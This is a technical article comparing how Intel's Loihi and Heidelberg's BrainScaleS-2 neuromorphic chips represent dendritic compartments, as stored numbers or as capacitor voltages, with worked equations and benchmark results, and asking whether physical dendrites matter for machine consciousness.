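# Dendritic compartments on neuromorphic chips, and whether physical rather than simulated dendrites matter for consciousness

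## Dendrites, compartments and neuromorphic chips

A neuromorphic chip is an integrated circuit that runs models of neurons and borrows parts of its layout from the nervous system. Most of these models treat a neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs and, when the total passes a threshold, emits a spike, the brief voltage pulse that travels to other neurons. In biological neurons, most inputs arrive at branches called dendrites, which can process them before they reach the soma, the cell body, where the output spike normally starts. Some chips therefore give a neuron separate dendritic compartments. Intel's Loihi stores a compartment's voltage as a number and updates it in steps, while BrainScaleS-2, a chip from Heidelberg University, holds it as a physical voltage on a capacitor. Some theories of consciousness give dendrites a central role, so this difference in hardware might matter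 for whether such a chip could be conscious.

### What dendrites do

The oldest account treats a dendrite as a leaky cable. *A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite?* (Stingl, Draguhn and Both, 2024) traces it to Wilfrid Rall, who applied the theory of electrical cables to neurons. The membrane stores charge like a capacitor but also leaks it, and the fluid inside the branch resists current along its length. So a pulse from a distant synapse (where another neuron delivers its signal) is smaller and lasts longer by the time it reaches the soma.

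Larkum, Zhu and Sakmann (1999), in *A new cellular mechanism for coupling inputs arriving at different cortical layers*, measured how much a dendritic input can weaken before it reaches the soma. They recorded from layer 5 pyramidal cells in slices of rat cortex. These cells have a soma deep in the cortex and a long apical dendrite that extends towards the surface, where it receives much of the cortex's feedback input. A current pulse injected into the dendrite 770 micrometres from the soma, with a peak of 0.3 nA, changed the voltage at the soma by 1.4 mV, far too little to make the cell fire.

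Delay and attenuation can be useful. Mannion and Kenyon (2023), in *Artificial Dendritic Computation*, describe neurons that use delay to locate sounds. A sound from the left reaches the left ear first, a dendritic branch delays that ear's signal by a matching amount, and the neuron fires when the signals from both ears coincide.

Dendrites also contain ion channels that open as the voltage rises, and these can turn a modest input into a large event. Hu, Glatz and Palmer (2026), in *Local processors*, sort these events by the channel that drives them. Sodium spikes rise and decay within milliseconds and stay near where they start. NMDA spikes depend on NMDA receptors, channels that open only when the transmitter glutamate has bound to them and the surrounding membrane is already depolarised (less negative inside than at rest). They last 50 to 100 ms and spread about 30 micrometres along a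 branch. Calcium spikes start in the apical dendrite, last tens to hundreds of milliseconds and can spread through the whole cell. Because NMDA receptors need both conditions to open, a branch responds to inputs that arrive together, roughly a logical AND. Hu and colleagues also cite a calcium-driven event in human cortical dendrites that can compute exclusive-or (one input or the other, but not both) within a single branch, a function that classically needs a network with a hidden layer.

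Stronger stimulation can convert an NMDA spike into a plateau potential, a long, self-sustaining voltage rise maintained by NMDA-receptor or calcium currents. In experiments reported in *Extrasynaptic Glutamate Receptor Activation as Cellular Bases for Dynamic Range Compression*, two electrical shocks beside a basal dendrite (one of the short branches near the soma) produced an NMDA spike of about 9 mV, measured at the soma. Five shocks at the same rate produced a plateau of about 16 mV that lasted about 260 ms and then collapsed. Plateaus were harder to obtain, occurring in 7 of 19 dendrites, while NMDA spikes occurred in 19 of 20. During an NMDA spike, calcium enters only near the active synapses, whereas during a plateau, according to *Spiny neurons of amygdala, striatum, and cortex use dendritic plateau potentials*, calcium rises throughout the branch.

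Long dendritic events need less precise timing to combine. *Active dendrites enable robust spiking computations despite timing jitter* describes a detailed computer model of a rat cortical neuron in which three NMDA spikes that began 50 ms apart at different sites still added up at the soma and made it fire.

Theories of consciousness have mostly focused on a different event, which Larkum and colleagues found by combining two inputs. A spike at the soma travels back up into the apical dendrite but does not set off a calcium spike there by itself, and neither does a weak 0.3 nA pulse to the dendrite. When the pulse began 5 ms after the current that triggered the somatic spike, the dendrite produced a calcium spike and the soma fired a burst of two or three spikes instead of one. All 27 cells tested could do this. On average, the combination required about 1.1 nA at the dendrite, half the current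 needed without a somatic spike. The best interval was 3 to 7 ms, and the threshold was slightly higher than usual when dendritic input came 10 to 130 ms after the somatic spike. One spike from a neighbouring inhibitory neuron abolished the calcium spike and the burst but left the first somatic spike intact.

Feedforward sensory input arrives mainly at the basal dendrites and feedback mainly at the apical ones, so the burst marks moments when sensory signals and context coincide in one cell. The evidence for the mechanism is solid, but it comes from slices in which electrodes mostly supplied the dendritic current. When Larkum and colleagues stimulated nerve fibres near the cortical surface instead, only 3 of 10 cells produced a full calcium spike. After drugs weakened inhibition, all three cells they tested produced one. These experiments don't show how often this happens in an awake brain.

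### The compartment equation

To model a dendrite, one cuts it into compartments, pieces small enough that each has nearly one voltage throughout. For each compartment,

C dV/dt = gL(EL − V) + Σj gc(Vj − V) + I

Here V is the compartment's voltage and t is time. C is its capacitance, the charge needed to change the voltage by one unit. gL is the leak conductance, which measures how easily current escapes through the membrane, and EL is the resting voltage towards which the leak pulls V. The sum runs over the neighbouring compartments j, each with its own voltage Vj. gc is the coupling conductance, which measures how easily current flows between the compartment and its neighbour, and it can differ from one neighbour to the next. I is any other current that enters the compartment, from synapses or from an electrode. In words, the charge that accumulates in a compartment is the charge that flows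 in minus the charge that flows out.

Two compartments already go a long way. As Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Long Short-term Memory with Two-Compartment Spiking Neuron*, recount, Rall's early models described passive dendrites, and the later Pinsky–Rinzel model captured the essentials of a hippocampal pyramidal cell with one compartment for the soma and one for the dendrite. Take that arrangement without any voltage-dependent channels. The soma and the apical compartment each have C = 100 pF and gL = 10 nS, a coupling conductance gc = 10 nS joins them, and from time zero a constant 300 pA flows into the apical compartment. Write x for the apical voltage and y for the somatic voltage, both measured from rest. Then

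C dx/dt = −gL x + gc(y − x) + I

C dy/dt = −gL y + gc(x − y)

Adding the two lines cancels the coupling terms, because the current that leaves one compartment enters the other. Subtracting them doubles the coupling:

C d(x + y)/dt = −gL(x + y) + I

C d(x − y)/dt = −(gL + 2gc)(x − y) + I

Each line now describes a single quantity that approaches a final value exponentially. The sum of the voltages settles at I/gL = 30 mV with a time constant of C/gL = 10 ms. The difference settles at I/(gL + 2gc) = 10 mV with a time constant of C/(gL + 2gc) = 3.33 ms. Half the sum plus or minus half the difference gives back the compartments:

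x(t) = 20 − 15 e^(−t/10) − 5 e^(−t/3.33)

y(t) = 10 − 15 e^(−t/10) + 5 e^(−t/3.33)

with t in milliseconds and the voltages in millivolts. The apical compartment ends 20 mV above rest and the soma 10 mV above rest. The lag shows up as well, since the apical voltage reaches half its final value after about 5.2 ms and the soma only after about 10.6 ms. If gc falls to zero, the apical compartment rises to 30 mV and the soma stays at rest; if gc becomes very large, both end at 15 mV. (The soma's 10 mV is no contradiction of the 1.4 mV in the rat cells, where the current was a brief pulse and the dendrite far longer.)

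In this passive neuron, doubling the current doubles both voltages, and no input produces a plateau or a calcium spike. To produce them, the equation needs another current whose conductance depends on V, so that a rise in voltage lets in current that raises the voltage further. *Action potential initiation in a two-compartment model of pyramidal neuron* simulates a neuron with the dendrite's calcium channels either blocked or active. When they are blocked, the firing rate grows smoothly as the apical current increases. When they are active, a strong enough apical current triggers a prolonged calcium spike, the soma fires a fast burst, and the curve of firing rate against current jumps.

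### Digital, analog and mixed-signal chips

An engineer can put this equation on a chip by calculating its solution or by building a circuit that obeys it. Digital chips calculate the solution, using transistors as switches and storing each voltage in the model as a string of bits. Analog chips use circuits that obey the equation, with continuously varying voltages and currents representing the model's variables. Mixed-signal chips combine the two, usually with analog neurons and digital communication of spikes.

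*Harnessing Slow Dynamics in Neuromorphic Computation* (2019) credits the word "neuromorphic" to the engineer Carver Mead, who applied it to analog systems. Frenkel, Bol and Indiveri explain in *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Approaches for the Design of Neuromorphic Processing Systems* (2021) that Mead observed that electrons cross a transistor by diffusion when it runs below its switching threshold, just as ions cross a membrane channel. Digital designs gained ground later, and *Efficient Neuromorphic Signal Processing with Loihi 2* (Orchard, Frady and colleagues, 2021) describes both generations of Intel's Loihi chip as part of that shift.

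A digital chip is programmable, and electrical noise barely affects it. It can also save space by time-multiplexing, which means using one circuit in turn for many neurons or compartments. Analog circuits can be compact and use little power, but small manufacturing differences, called device mismatch, make nominally identical circuits behave differently, so engineers have to calibrate them. Analog circuits that run above the switching threshold can also work much faster than biology. Frenkel and colleagues give acceleration factors from a thousand to a hundred thousand. At a factor of a thousand, a 10 ms time constant shrinks to 10 microseconds.

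Frenkel and colleagues contrast analog circuits, which *emulate* neurons, with digital ones, which *simulate* them. Other engineers use the words more loosely. According to *Six networks on a universal neuromorphic computing substrate* (2012), "emulation" generally covers any network that runs on neuromorphic hardware, which would include the Loihi chip, and *Brian2Loihi* (2021) uses "emulator" for ordinary software that imitates Loihi. The narrower usage captures the physical difference at issue. In that usage, a simulation calculates a model's states as numbers, here on digital circuits, while an emulation is a circuit whose own voltages and currents follow the model's equations.

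Emulations vary in how closely they resemble the cell. Below threshold, the physics of a transistor resembles that of an ion channel. Above threshold, as Frenkel and colleagues point out, electrons drift instead of diffusing, and the designer builds circuits to match the neuron's equations term by term. The circuit then resembles the neuron only in the equations it implements.

### Clocks, time steps and continuous change

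Digital circuits can be clocked or asynchronous. In a clocked circuit, a shared signal sets when every part updates. An asynchronous circuit has no such signal, and its parts coordinate by exchanging messages when they finish their work. Loihi is asynchronous, but it still advances its neurons in time steps, fixed intervals of model time after which it updates the stored states. According to *Neuromorphic Nearest-Neighbor Search Using Intel's Pohoiki Springs* (2020), each core sends its neighbours a barrier message when it has completed the current step, and the mesh moves to the next step once these messages have circulated. A step with many spikes to process therefore takes longer in real time than one with few. *A Compute and Communication Runtime Model for Loihi 2* (2026) shows that Loihi 2 keeps this arrangement.

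On such a chip, time in the model is distinct from real time. *Mapping and Validating a Point Neuron Model on Intel's Neuromorphic Hardware Loihi* (2021) likens the update to explicit Euler integration, which calculates the rate of change from the present values, multiplies it by the length of the step and adds the result. The model has no voltage between steps, whatever the transistors are doing. The procedure is also exactly repeatable, and the Brian2Loihi software matched every spike of a Loihi neuron over 100,000 steps.

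BrainScaleS-2's neurons change continuously for as long as current flows, with no discrete time steps. In *A scalable approach to modeling on accelerated neuromorphic hardware*, Müller, Arnold and colleagues (2022) compare a run to a laboratory experiment, because nobody can interrupt the dynamics or repeat them exactly. In *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system*, Ilmberger and Schemmel (2025) note that continuous operation also rules out time-multiplexing during a run, because a capacitor whose voltage represents one compartment cannot also represent another.

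Some hardware falls between these cases. *Scalable neuromorphic computing from autonomous spiking dynamics in a clockless reconfigurable chip* (2026) describes networks of spiking neurons made from ordinary digital logic without a clock. The gates have two nominal levels, but spike timing comes from the transistors' own nanosecond-scale response, and the paper calls the dynamics "quasi-analog". Anyone who thinks continuous physical change matters for consciousness would have to decide whether such a chip has enough of it.

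### The question about consciousness

If a theory ties consciousness to a dendritic mechanism, whether a chip must physically have that mechanism or can calculate it depends on what the theory takes the mechanism to be. The usual candidate is the calcium event in layer 5 cells, which *Apical integration theory provides a neural basis for understanding disorganization and consciousness* uses in an account of schizophrenia. Suppose that a theory of this kind is right about brains. A digital chip could store a number for the apical voltage, raise it for some tens of milliseconds whenever apical input closely follows a somatic spike, and send out a burst. In an analog chip, a physical voltage could rise on one capacitor and drive current into another. The two chips might send out practically identical spikes, so their output alone would not show whether either has the mechanism. The theory could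 take the mechanism to be a pattern of dependence among states, which a calculation may share, or a physical process of charges and currents, which a calculation only describes. Even on the second reading, the analog chip would not automatically qualify, since it contains no calcium and no membrane. It can also be unclear which mechanism an analog chip physically has. The same silicon can hold two coupled compartments in one experiment and two isolated ones in the next, and according to *Concepts and Paradigms for Neuromorphic Programming* (2023), reconfiguring such a machine can count as running another program on the same hardware or as making a different physical system.

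## Intel's Loihi: compartments as stored numbers

Loihi is a research chip that Intel announced in September 2017. *Loihi* (2018), the paper that introduced it, lists dendritic compartments among the chip's new features, along with synaptic delays and programmable learning rules. Each of the chip's 128 neuromorphic cores has up to 1,024 compartments, for a total of up to 131,072 (Davies, *Loihi Architecture overview*, 2019). A neuron can occupy one compartment or several, so a neuron with ten compartments uses as many as ten single-compartment neurons.

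### One time step in a core

A spike reaches a core as a short message that carries the number of an axon, the output line of the neuron that fired, but no voltage. The core's synapse unit uses that number to look up a list of targets in memory. Each entry consists of a compartment, a weight of up to 9 bits that sets how strongly the input acts, and a delay. The unit adds the weight to a running total for the target compartment, with separate totals for the coming time steps so that a delayed input counts in the right one.

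The dendrite unit then updates the compartments. Each has a current u and a voltage v, both whole numbers in memory. *Brian2Loihi* gives the voltage update as

v[t] = v[t−1] · (2¹² − δ)/2¹² + u[t] + b

Here v[t−1] is the voltage from the previous step, b is a constant bias set by the programmer, and δ is a whole number that sets how much of the voltage leaks away in each step. The current u decays in the same way and gains the weights of incoming spikes. If v passes the threshold, the compartment emits a spike and v returns to zero. The formula is forward (or explicit) Euler integration of a leaky compartment. For a time constant of 10 ms and steps of 1 ms, the voltage should lose a tenth of its value per step, which requires a δ of 409.6, rounded to 410.

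These numbers have no physical units. The programmer decides what value corresponds to one millivolt and how many milliseconds each time step represents. *Accurate Mapping of RNNs on Neuromorphic Hardware with Adaptive Spiking Neurons* (Boeshertz and Nair, 2024) reports that the numbers must stay within ±2²³, or about ±8.4 million.

The 1,024 compartments in a core share the same update logic, which processes them in turn, fetching each one's settings and state and writing back the result. Davies draws this as a row of separate stages and notes that the drawing shows time-multiplexing "unrolled in space". Physically, then, a compartment is a set of memory entries plus a recurring turn at a shared circuit. Whether that counts as dedicated hardware for a dendrite is debatable. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to a system's physical causes and effects, so it would have to start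 from the shared circuits rather than the dendritic tree the programmer defined.

When a compartment that serves as a soma passes its threshold, the axon unit looks up where the neuron's output goes and sends a message to each destination core. A learning unit can also adjust the weights. The barrier messages described earlier then end the step. According to WikiChip's *Loihi*, they first flush out any spikes still in transit, then signal every core to move from step t to step t + 1. In a graph search that Davies reports, run on up to 32 chips, a step took less than 30 microseconds, and about 3.9 microseconds after the latest optimisation, although the same step might represent a millisecond of a neuron's activity.

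The phrase "clocked digital processors," used to contrast computers with brains, fits Loihi only loosely. The chip is digital and its model advances in lockstep, but no clock paces the neuron circuits. Davies (2018), in *Mike Davies NICE Loihi Intro Talk 2018*, describes the neuromorphic cores as asynchronous circuits that work alongside three conventional synchronous (clocked) x86 processors. The cores are asynchronous because the number of spikes and the length of each target list vary, and a fixed rhythm would leave fast stages idle while slow ones finished.

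### What a step of one millisecond costs

The two-compartment neuron worked through above, with 300 pA flowing into its apical compartment from time zero, shows how far a stepped calculation drifts from the continuous equation. The first forward-Euler step uses the rates at time zero, when both compartments are at rest, so nothing leaks and nothing flows between them. The whole 300 pA charges the apical compartment for 1 ms, which raises it by 300 pA × 1 ms / 100 pF = 3.00 mV. The soma receives nothing and stays at 0. The exact values after 1 ms are 2.72 mV and 0.13 mV, because in the continuous system current starts to leak away and to cross to the soma as soon as the apical voltage begins to rise. Shorter steps catch more of this:

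| Step length | Apical voltage at 1 ms (mV) | Somatic voltage at 1 ms (mV) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 3.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.5 ms | 2.850 | 0.075 |
| 0.1 ms | 2.747 | 0.121 |
| Exact | 2.723 | 0.132 |

Making the step ten times shorter cuts the error roughly tenfold but requires ten times as many updates. The error also shrinks as the neuron settles. After ten steps of 1 ms, the calculated voltages are 14.63 mV and 4.91 mV, against exact values of 14.23 mV and 4.73 mV, and both the calculated and exact voltages settle at 20 mV and 10 mV. The difference between the two compartments' voltages has a time constant of 3.33 ms. With steps longer than that, the calculated difference overshoots its final value and oscillates around it, and with steps longer than 6.67 ms, the oscillation grows without limit.

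On Loihi, shorter time steps also stop helping at some point, because δ is a whole number out of 4,096. Each compartment in the example loses a fifth of its voltage per millisecond to leak and coupling together. At 1 ms per step, δ should be 819.2, and rounding it to 819 changes the decay by 0.02%. At 0.01 ms per step, δ should be 8.192, and rounding it to 8 changes the decay by 2.3%.

### Values pass up the tree

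Step length affects only precision. The way Loihi joins compartments departs further from the equation, in which current can flow either way between neighbours. *Two-compartment neuronal spiking model expressing brain-state specific apical-amplification, -isolation and -drive regimes* (2023) describes the compartment models of NEST, a widely used neural simulator, as trees in which the coupling along each branch is symmetric because current is conserved.

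Loihi's compartments form a tree too, but Davies shows values moving along it in only one direction. The core updates its compartments in numbered order. After its update, a compartment can push an output value onto a stack, a small memory that returns the most recent entry first. A later compartment can take up to two values, A and B, off the stack and combine them with its own state in what Intel calls a join operation. It can add A and B to its current u, or set u to the largest or smallest of the three. It can let its current and B through only if compartment A has just spiked, or only if it has not. It can also combine spikes with a logical OR or AND. Inputs come only from lower-numbered compartments, and Davies's diagrams show no path by which a parent compartment changes its child through the join.

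On such a one-way tree, each compartment of the example neuron still loses a fifth of its voltage per millisecond and the soma still receives current through the coupling, but no current returns from the soma. With 300 pA into the apical compartment, the apical and somatic voltages settle at 15 mV and 7.5 mV instead of 20 mV and 10 mV. A programmer can correct this by slowing the apical decay. If the 300 pA goes into the soma instead, the two-way neuron's soma settles at 20 mV and raises the apical compartment to 10 mV. In the one-way tree the apical compartment stays at zero, whatever the decay rates.

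(The order of updating matters as well. If the soma takes from the stack the value that the dendrite has just calculated, it reaches 0.30 mV in the first 1 ms step, where ordinary forward Euler leaves it at 0 and the exact answer is 0.13 mV.)

The missing direction is the important one for theories centred on the calcium event in layer 5 cells, because that event depends on a somatic spike travelling back into the apical dendrite. On Loihi, the soma can instead send an ordinary spike through a synapse to a compartment of its own neuron, and the synapse's weight is added to that compartment's total at a later step. A programmer could use this input to keep a "window" compartment active for several steps, and use the gated join to pass apical input only while the window is open. The soma would then receive the result from the apical compartment and could fire a burst. Steps of 1 ms are short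 enough to represent the 3 to 7 ms interval that Larkum and colleagues found most effective in rat cells.

This would reproduce the timing rule, but the backward signal would be a single message with a preset weight, so it would carry no information about how far the soma's voltage had risen. Below threshold, the soma would not affect the dendrite. This arrangement could satisfy a theory that requires only that apical input and somatic output combine within a few milliseconds, but not one that requires the two parts of the cell to affect each other continuously, even if that theory allowed for digital hardware.

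### What people have used the compartments for

The word "compartment" suggests a dendrite, but Loihi programmers also use compartments as extra memory. *An Efficient Spiking Neural Network for Recognizing Gestures with a DVS Camera* (Massa, Marchisio and colleagues, 2020) describes a "soft reset", in which a neuron that spikes keeps the part of its voltage that exceeded the threshold instead of returning to zero. This is more accurate than resetting to zero, but on Loihi it doubles the number of compartments per neuron. In *Adding NxSDK code to Nengo-Loihi/Nengo*, a thread on the forum for the Nengo modelling software, a user wants to put a layer of three-compartment neurons between two layers of an image-processing network, with one compartment combining the outputs of the other two. A developer replies that Nengo's Loihi version treats every neuron as a single compartment, so the user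 would have to connect the compartments with Intel's lower-level tools.

Boeshertz and Nair tested a two-compartment design of this sort on speech recognition. They aimed to train a recurrent neural network by conventional methods and then convert it into spiking neurons. The units of a recurrent network feed back into it, so they retain information about earlier input. Small conversion errors also build up in such networks, so each spiking neuron has to follow its conventional counterpart closely.

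They used a sigma-delta neuron, which spikes only when its input has moved away from its running estimate of that input. Each neuron needs four variables and a Loihi compartment stores two, so each neuron takes two compartments. In the "dendritic" compartment, incoming spikes add to a current u, which feeds a voltage i. The join between the compartments adds i to the voltage of the "somatic" compartment, whose other variable, s, is the running estimate. While i exceeds s, the somatic voltage climbs. When it crosses the threshold, the neuron spikes. The spike returns to the somatic compartment through an inhibitory synapse and raises s, which then decays until the next spike corrects it. The value of s therefore tracks the input and represents the activation of the corresponding unit in the original network.

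The limit on stored values constrained the weights. Scaling the weights up makes better use of whole-number precision, but it also enlarges every sum, and sums beyond ±2²³ overflow. Boeshertz and Nair therefore used only 3 of the 8 available bits for each weight, and trained the original network with 3-bit weights to match. They ran the recurrent layers and the output layer on Loihi and simulated the first layer on a conventional computer. The tests were Heidelberg Digits, 10,000 recordings of spoken English and German digits, and Google Speech Commands, one-second recordings of single words. Accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

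| Test | Original network | Spiking simulation | Loihi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heidelberg Digits | 99.69 | 99.69 | 99.33 |
| Speech Commands, version 1 | 93.56 | 93.19 | 92.08 |
| Speech Commands, version 2, 12 classes | 95.07 | 93.13 | 92.8 |
| Speech Commands, version 2, full vocabulary | 94.03 | 93.33 | 92.4 |

The conversion works, with a loss of between 0.4 and 2.3 points on the chip. On the last test, an earlier neuromorphic system had reached only 71.1 and a conventional transformer network reached 98.1, so the result is competitive only among neuromorphic systems. It is slight evidence about dendrites, because the dendritic compartment smooths the input and passes it on, receives nothing back from the soma, and has no plateau or calcium event. The paper gives the number of variables as the reason for having two compartments.

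Cardwell and Chance, in *Dendritic Computation for Neuromorphic Applications*, come closer to what biological dendrites do. They used dendrites on Loihi to detect the direction of a moving stimulus and to recognise patterns spread over space and time. A dendrite can detect direction because distant inputs take longer to reach the soma. Signals from a stimulus moving inwards from the far end arrive together and add up, while signals from one moving outwards arrive one after another. A one-way tree is enough for this, since the signals only need to travel towards the soma.

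### Checking Loihi against a conventional simulator

Loihi's accuracy is easier to measure for neurons with a single compartment. *Mapping and Validating a Point Neuron Model on Intel's Neuromorphic Hardware Loihi* compares the chip with NEST on leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which have one compartment with a leak and a threshold. NEST advances this model with an exact formula instead of forward Euler. The tests used 50 sets of parameters from the Allen Institute's recordings of mouse cells, and each run covered 500 ms in 500 steps. The authors converted Loihi's unitless voltages back to millivolts and compared the two traces point by point.

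The correlation was 0.999992 when a constant current drove the neuron and 0.999942 when incoming spikes did. Correlation is unaffected by a constant difference in scale, but the root-mean-square errors were also small, about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ and 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ in the paper's units of millivolts per millisecond. Loihi was also faster, taking 3.16 seconds to run a network of 20 neurons that took 16.08 seconds in the conventional simulation. A network of 10,000 neurons took 109 seconds rather than 1,460. These times are far longer than a few microseconds per step would suggest, so they probably include loading the network and reading out the voltages.

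In a follow-up, *Sensitivity analysis of point neuron model simulations implemented on neuromorphic hardware*, Dey and Dimitrov (2023) varied the model's parameters one at a time and then in pairs. The match remained good for most parameters, but a few needed more precise values.

Both studies compare one simulation with another. They show that Loihi solves the point-neuron equation accurately, but not that the equation describes a mouse neuron well, and neither tests the connections between compartments. Dey and Dimitrov call Loihi a "transition technology" between conventional computers and analog neuromorphic systems, because it keeps each neuron's state close to the circuits that update it but is fully digital.

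### Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker

Loihi 2 succeeded the first chip in 2021 and removes some of these limits. According to the web page *Loihi 2*, programmers can write their own neuron models in microcode, a low-level instruction set that runs on the neuron cores. A spike can also be graded, meaning it carries a number instead of only marking that a neuron fired. The chip still has 128 neuron cores.

With programmable neurons, compartments no longer have to be joined in a one-way tree. A programmer could put the apical and somatic voltages into a single neuron program, calculate the coupling current from their difference, and add it to one while subtracting it from the other. A few more instructions could produce a plateau by holding the apical voltage high for 40 steps whenever strong apical input arrives within a few steps after a somatic spike. Alternatively, a graded spike could send the soma's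 voltage to a separate apical compartment, one step late. Either version would let the soma influence the dendrite, which the first chip's joins don't allow. The coupling conductance would still be a number in a formula, and no coupling current would flow between two places on the chip.

Such models reduce the number of neurons a chip can hold, because neurons with more variables and longer programs need more memory, as well as more time per step. WikiChip gives Loihi 2 a capacity of 1,048,576 neurons, an average of 8,192 per core. Intel gives a maximum of 1.15 billion neurons and a power draw of 2,600 watts for Hala Point, a system of 1,152 Loihi 2 chips. Both neuron totals are for simple neurons, so the systems would hold fewer complex ones.

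SpiNNaker, a neuromorphic machine from the University of Manchester, is closer to an ordinary computer. As Dey and Dimitrov note, it consists of standard processor cores. A neuron on SpiNNaker is a program, and its compartments are variables that the program updates, so two-way coupling, calcium currents or a more accurate integration method can be added in code if there is time to run it. None of the hardware is specific to dendrites, and the only part specialised for neurons is the network that carries large numbers of small spike messages between cores. Loihi 2 also runs neuron programs, so the line between the two machines is not sharp. *Neuromorphic Intermediate Representation* (2023) presents a common format for describing neuron models that connects seven software simulators with four hardware platforms, including Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker's successor, SpiNNaker2. If what matters for consciousness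 is the pattern of dependence among a model's states, it should not matter which of these digital machines is used, provided that each calculates the same model accurately enough.

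## BrainScaleS-2: compartments as voltages on capacitors

On BrainScaleS-2, the coupling current between compartments flows through a resistor, whereas a Loihi 2 program would calculate it. The chip has 512 neuron circuits in two rows of 256. Each circuit has its own capacitor, whose voltage represents that of a piece of membrane. According to *The BrainScaleS-2 Accelerated Neuromorphic System With Hybrid Plasticity*, "no differential equation gets solved" while a network runs.

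### The neuron circuit

Each circuit follows the adaptive exponential integrate-and-fire model, or AdEx. Aamir, Müller and colleagues (2018), in *A Mixed-Signal Structured AdEx Neuron for Accelerated Neuromorphic Cores*, describe the model and a prototype of the circuit. In the notation used above, the model is

C dV/dt = gL(EL − V) + gL ΔT e^((V − VT)/ΔT) − w + I

τw dw/dt = a(V − EL) − w

The first line is the compartment equation with two extra terms. The exponential term is tiny until V approaches VT, then grows by a factor of e each time V rises by another ΔT, so the voltage accelerates towards the firing threshold. The variable w is an adaptation current that follows V with a time constant τw and a strength a. It also jumps by a fixed amount at each spike, which usually makes a neuron fire more slowly under constant input. I is the sum of the remaining currents, from synapses and neighbouring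 compartments.

On the chip, V is the voltage across a capacitor of up to 2.36 pF in the prototype. An amplifier supplies the leak current, which is proportional to the difference between V and a preset leak voltage. The adaptation current depends on the voltage of a separate 2 pF capacitor, which charges and discharges through a tunable resistor. The exponential term comes from a transistor operated below its switching threshold, where its current grows exponentially with its gate voltage. So the chip obtains the exponential term directly from transistor physics and the other terms from circuits designed to match them.

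Each neuron circuit has a column of 256 synapses. *An Accelerated Analog Neuromorphic Hardware System Emulating NMDA- and Calcium-Based Non-Linear Dendrites* (Schemmel, Kriener and colleagues, 2017) describes how these synapses process a spike. The sending neuron's address travels along a row of synapses, and each synapse compares it with an address in its own memory. If the addresses match, the synapse draws a 4-nanosecond current pulse with an amplitude proportional to the synapse's weight. The pulse changes the charge on a wire, and the charge recovers through an adjustable resistor over about 2 microseconds. The neuron therefore receives a smoothly decaying current that lasts about 500 times as long as the pulse.

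### Joining circuits into dendrites

A switch can connect a circuit's capacitor directly to a neighbour's in the same row or in the other row. The two capacitors then share one voltage, and *Structured Neurons*, a tutorial from Electronic Visions, the Heidelberg group that built the chip, treats them as a single compartment. The larger compartment has twice as many synapses, but each synapse changes the voltage less because the same charge spreads over a larger capacitance.

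A wire that runs along the row can couple two compartments while keeping them separate. Each circuit can connect to this wire through a plain switch or its own tunable resistor. If one circuit uses the switch and another uses its resistor, the current between them is gc times the difference between their voltages, which is the coupling term of the compartment equation. Other switches cut the wire into sections, so several neurons can use the same row without affecting one another.

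A compartment in the middle of a chain has to connect to two sections of the wire, one for each neighbour. It consists of two circuits joined by a switch, each connected to a different section. Müller and colleagues show a dendrite in which a trunk of two compartments splits into two branches of two compartments each. Each of the six compartments needs at least two circuits, so the dendrite takes at least 12, and a chip has room for at most 42 such dendrites.

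Finding a workable arrangement by hand is tedious, and the group's software checks whether a proposed one is valid. *Placement strategies for multi-compartment neurons on BrainScaleS-2* (Baumeister, 2024) tested algorithms that place randomly generated neurons on the chip. Trying every arrangement failed for larger neurons, while a rule-based method and an evolutionary one each placed a significant number. EBRAINS, a European research infrastructure that gives scientists access to the chip, reports plans for systems of at least 120 chips with more than 61,000 neurons. Each of these neurons is a single circuit, so the system would hold only about 5,000 dendrites with six compartments each.

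### The two-compartment neuron in microseconds

These circuits respond about 1,000 times faster than biological neurons. This acceleration factor was a design target for the 2017 circuits, and Stock, Kaiser and colleagues (2024) still report it for the present chip in *Parametrizing analog multi-compartment neurons with genetic algorithms*. According to *Surrogate gradients for analog neuromorphic computing*, the speed comes from small capacitances and comparatively large currents.

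The two-compartment neuron from the first section has capacitances of 100 pF and conductances of 10 nS, so its time constant C/gL is 10 milliseconds. The prototype's largest capacitor is 2.36 pF, about 42 times smaller. If the experimenter uses this capacitance for each compartment and also makes the conductances 23.6 times larger, at 236 nS (a coupling resistor of about 4.2 megaohms), the time constant falls to 10 microseconds, a thousandth of the original. The time constant of the difference between the two voltages, C/(gL + 2gc), falls by the same factor, from 3.33 milliseconds to 3.33 microseconds.

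The experimenter can also scale up the voltages to make them easier to measure. If 10 mV on the chip represents 1 mV in the neuron, a current of 70.8 nA corresponds to the original 300 pA. The apical capacitor then settles 200 mV above its resting voltage and the somatic one 100 mV above. Both voltages follow the same curves as before, in microseconds instead of milliseconds. The chip's fast converter can record these curves in detail because it measures a voltage 29 million times a second, or nearly 100 times during the 3.33-microsecond time constant.

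Of the 70.8 nA that enters the apical compartment, 47.2 nA leaks away there and 23.6 nA, about 150,000 electrons per microsecond, crosses the resistor to the soma and leaks away there. If the current is injected into the soma instead, with no change to the circuit, the somatic capacitor settles at 200 mV and the apical one at 100 mV. On the first Loihi chip, the apical compartment would stay at zero because the joins between compartments are one-way.

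The calculation assumes an ideal resistor and two identical circuits. The real resistor is built from transistors, and the circuits differ slightly, so a measured trace would deviate from these values.

### Spikes and plateaus from one circuit

Two passive compartments produce no dendritic spikes. Schemmel and colleagues added a circuit that can imitate sodium spikes, calcium spikes or NMDA plateaus, depending on its settings. In this circuit, a comparator checks the membrane voltage against a threshold, and an amplifier pulls the membrane towards a target voltage with a set conductance. At rest, the amplifier uses the leak voltage and leak conductance. When the membrane crosses the threshold, the amplifier switches to a different voltage and conductance until a timer runs out, and then returns to the leak values.

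For a sodium-like spike, the experimenter sets the alternative voltage to the reset voltage, usually below rest, and uses the highest conductance and a short time. When the membrane crosses the threshold, the circuit sends out a digital spike, and the membrane drops to the reset voltage and stays there, unable to fire again, for the refractory period. For an NMDA plateau, the alternative voltage lies above the threshold and the timer runs for longer, so the membrane jumps up and stays there. A calcium plateau uses the same mechanism with its own threshold, voltage, conductance and duration. The timer can run for up to several hundred milliseconds of biological time.

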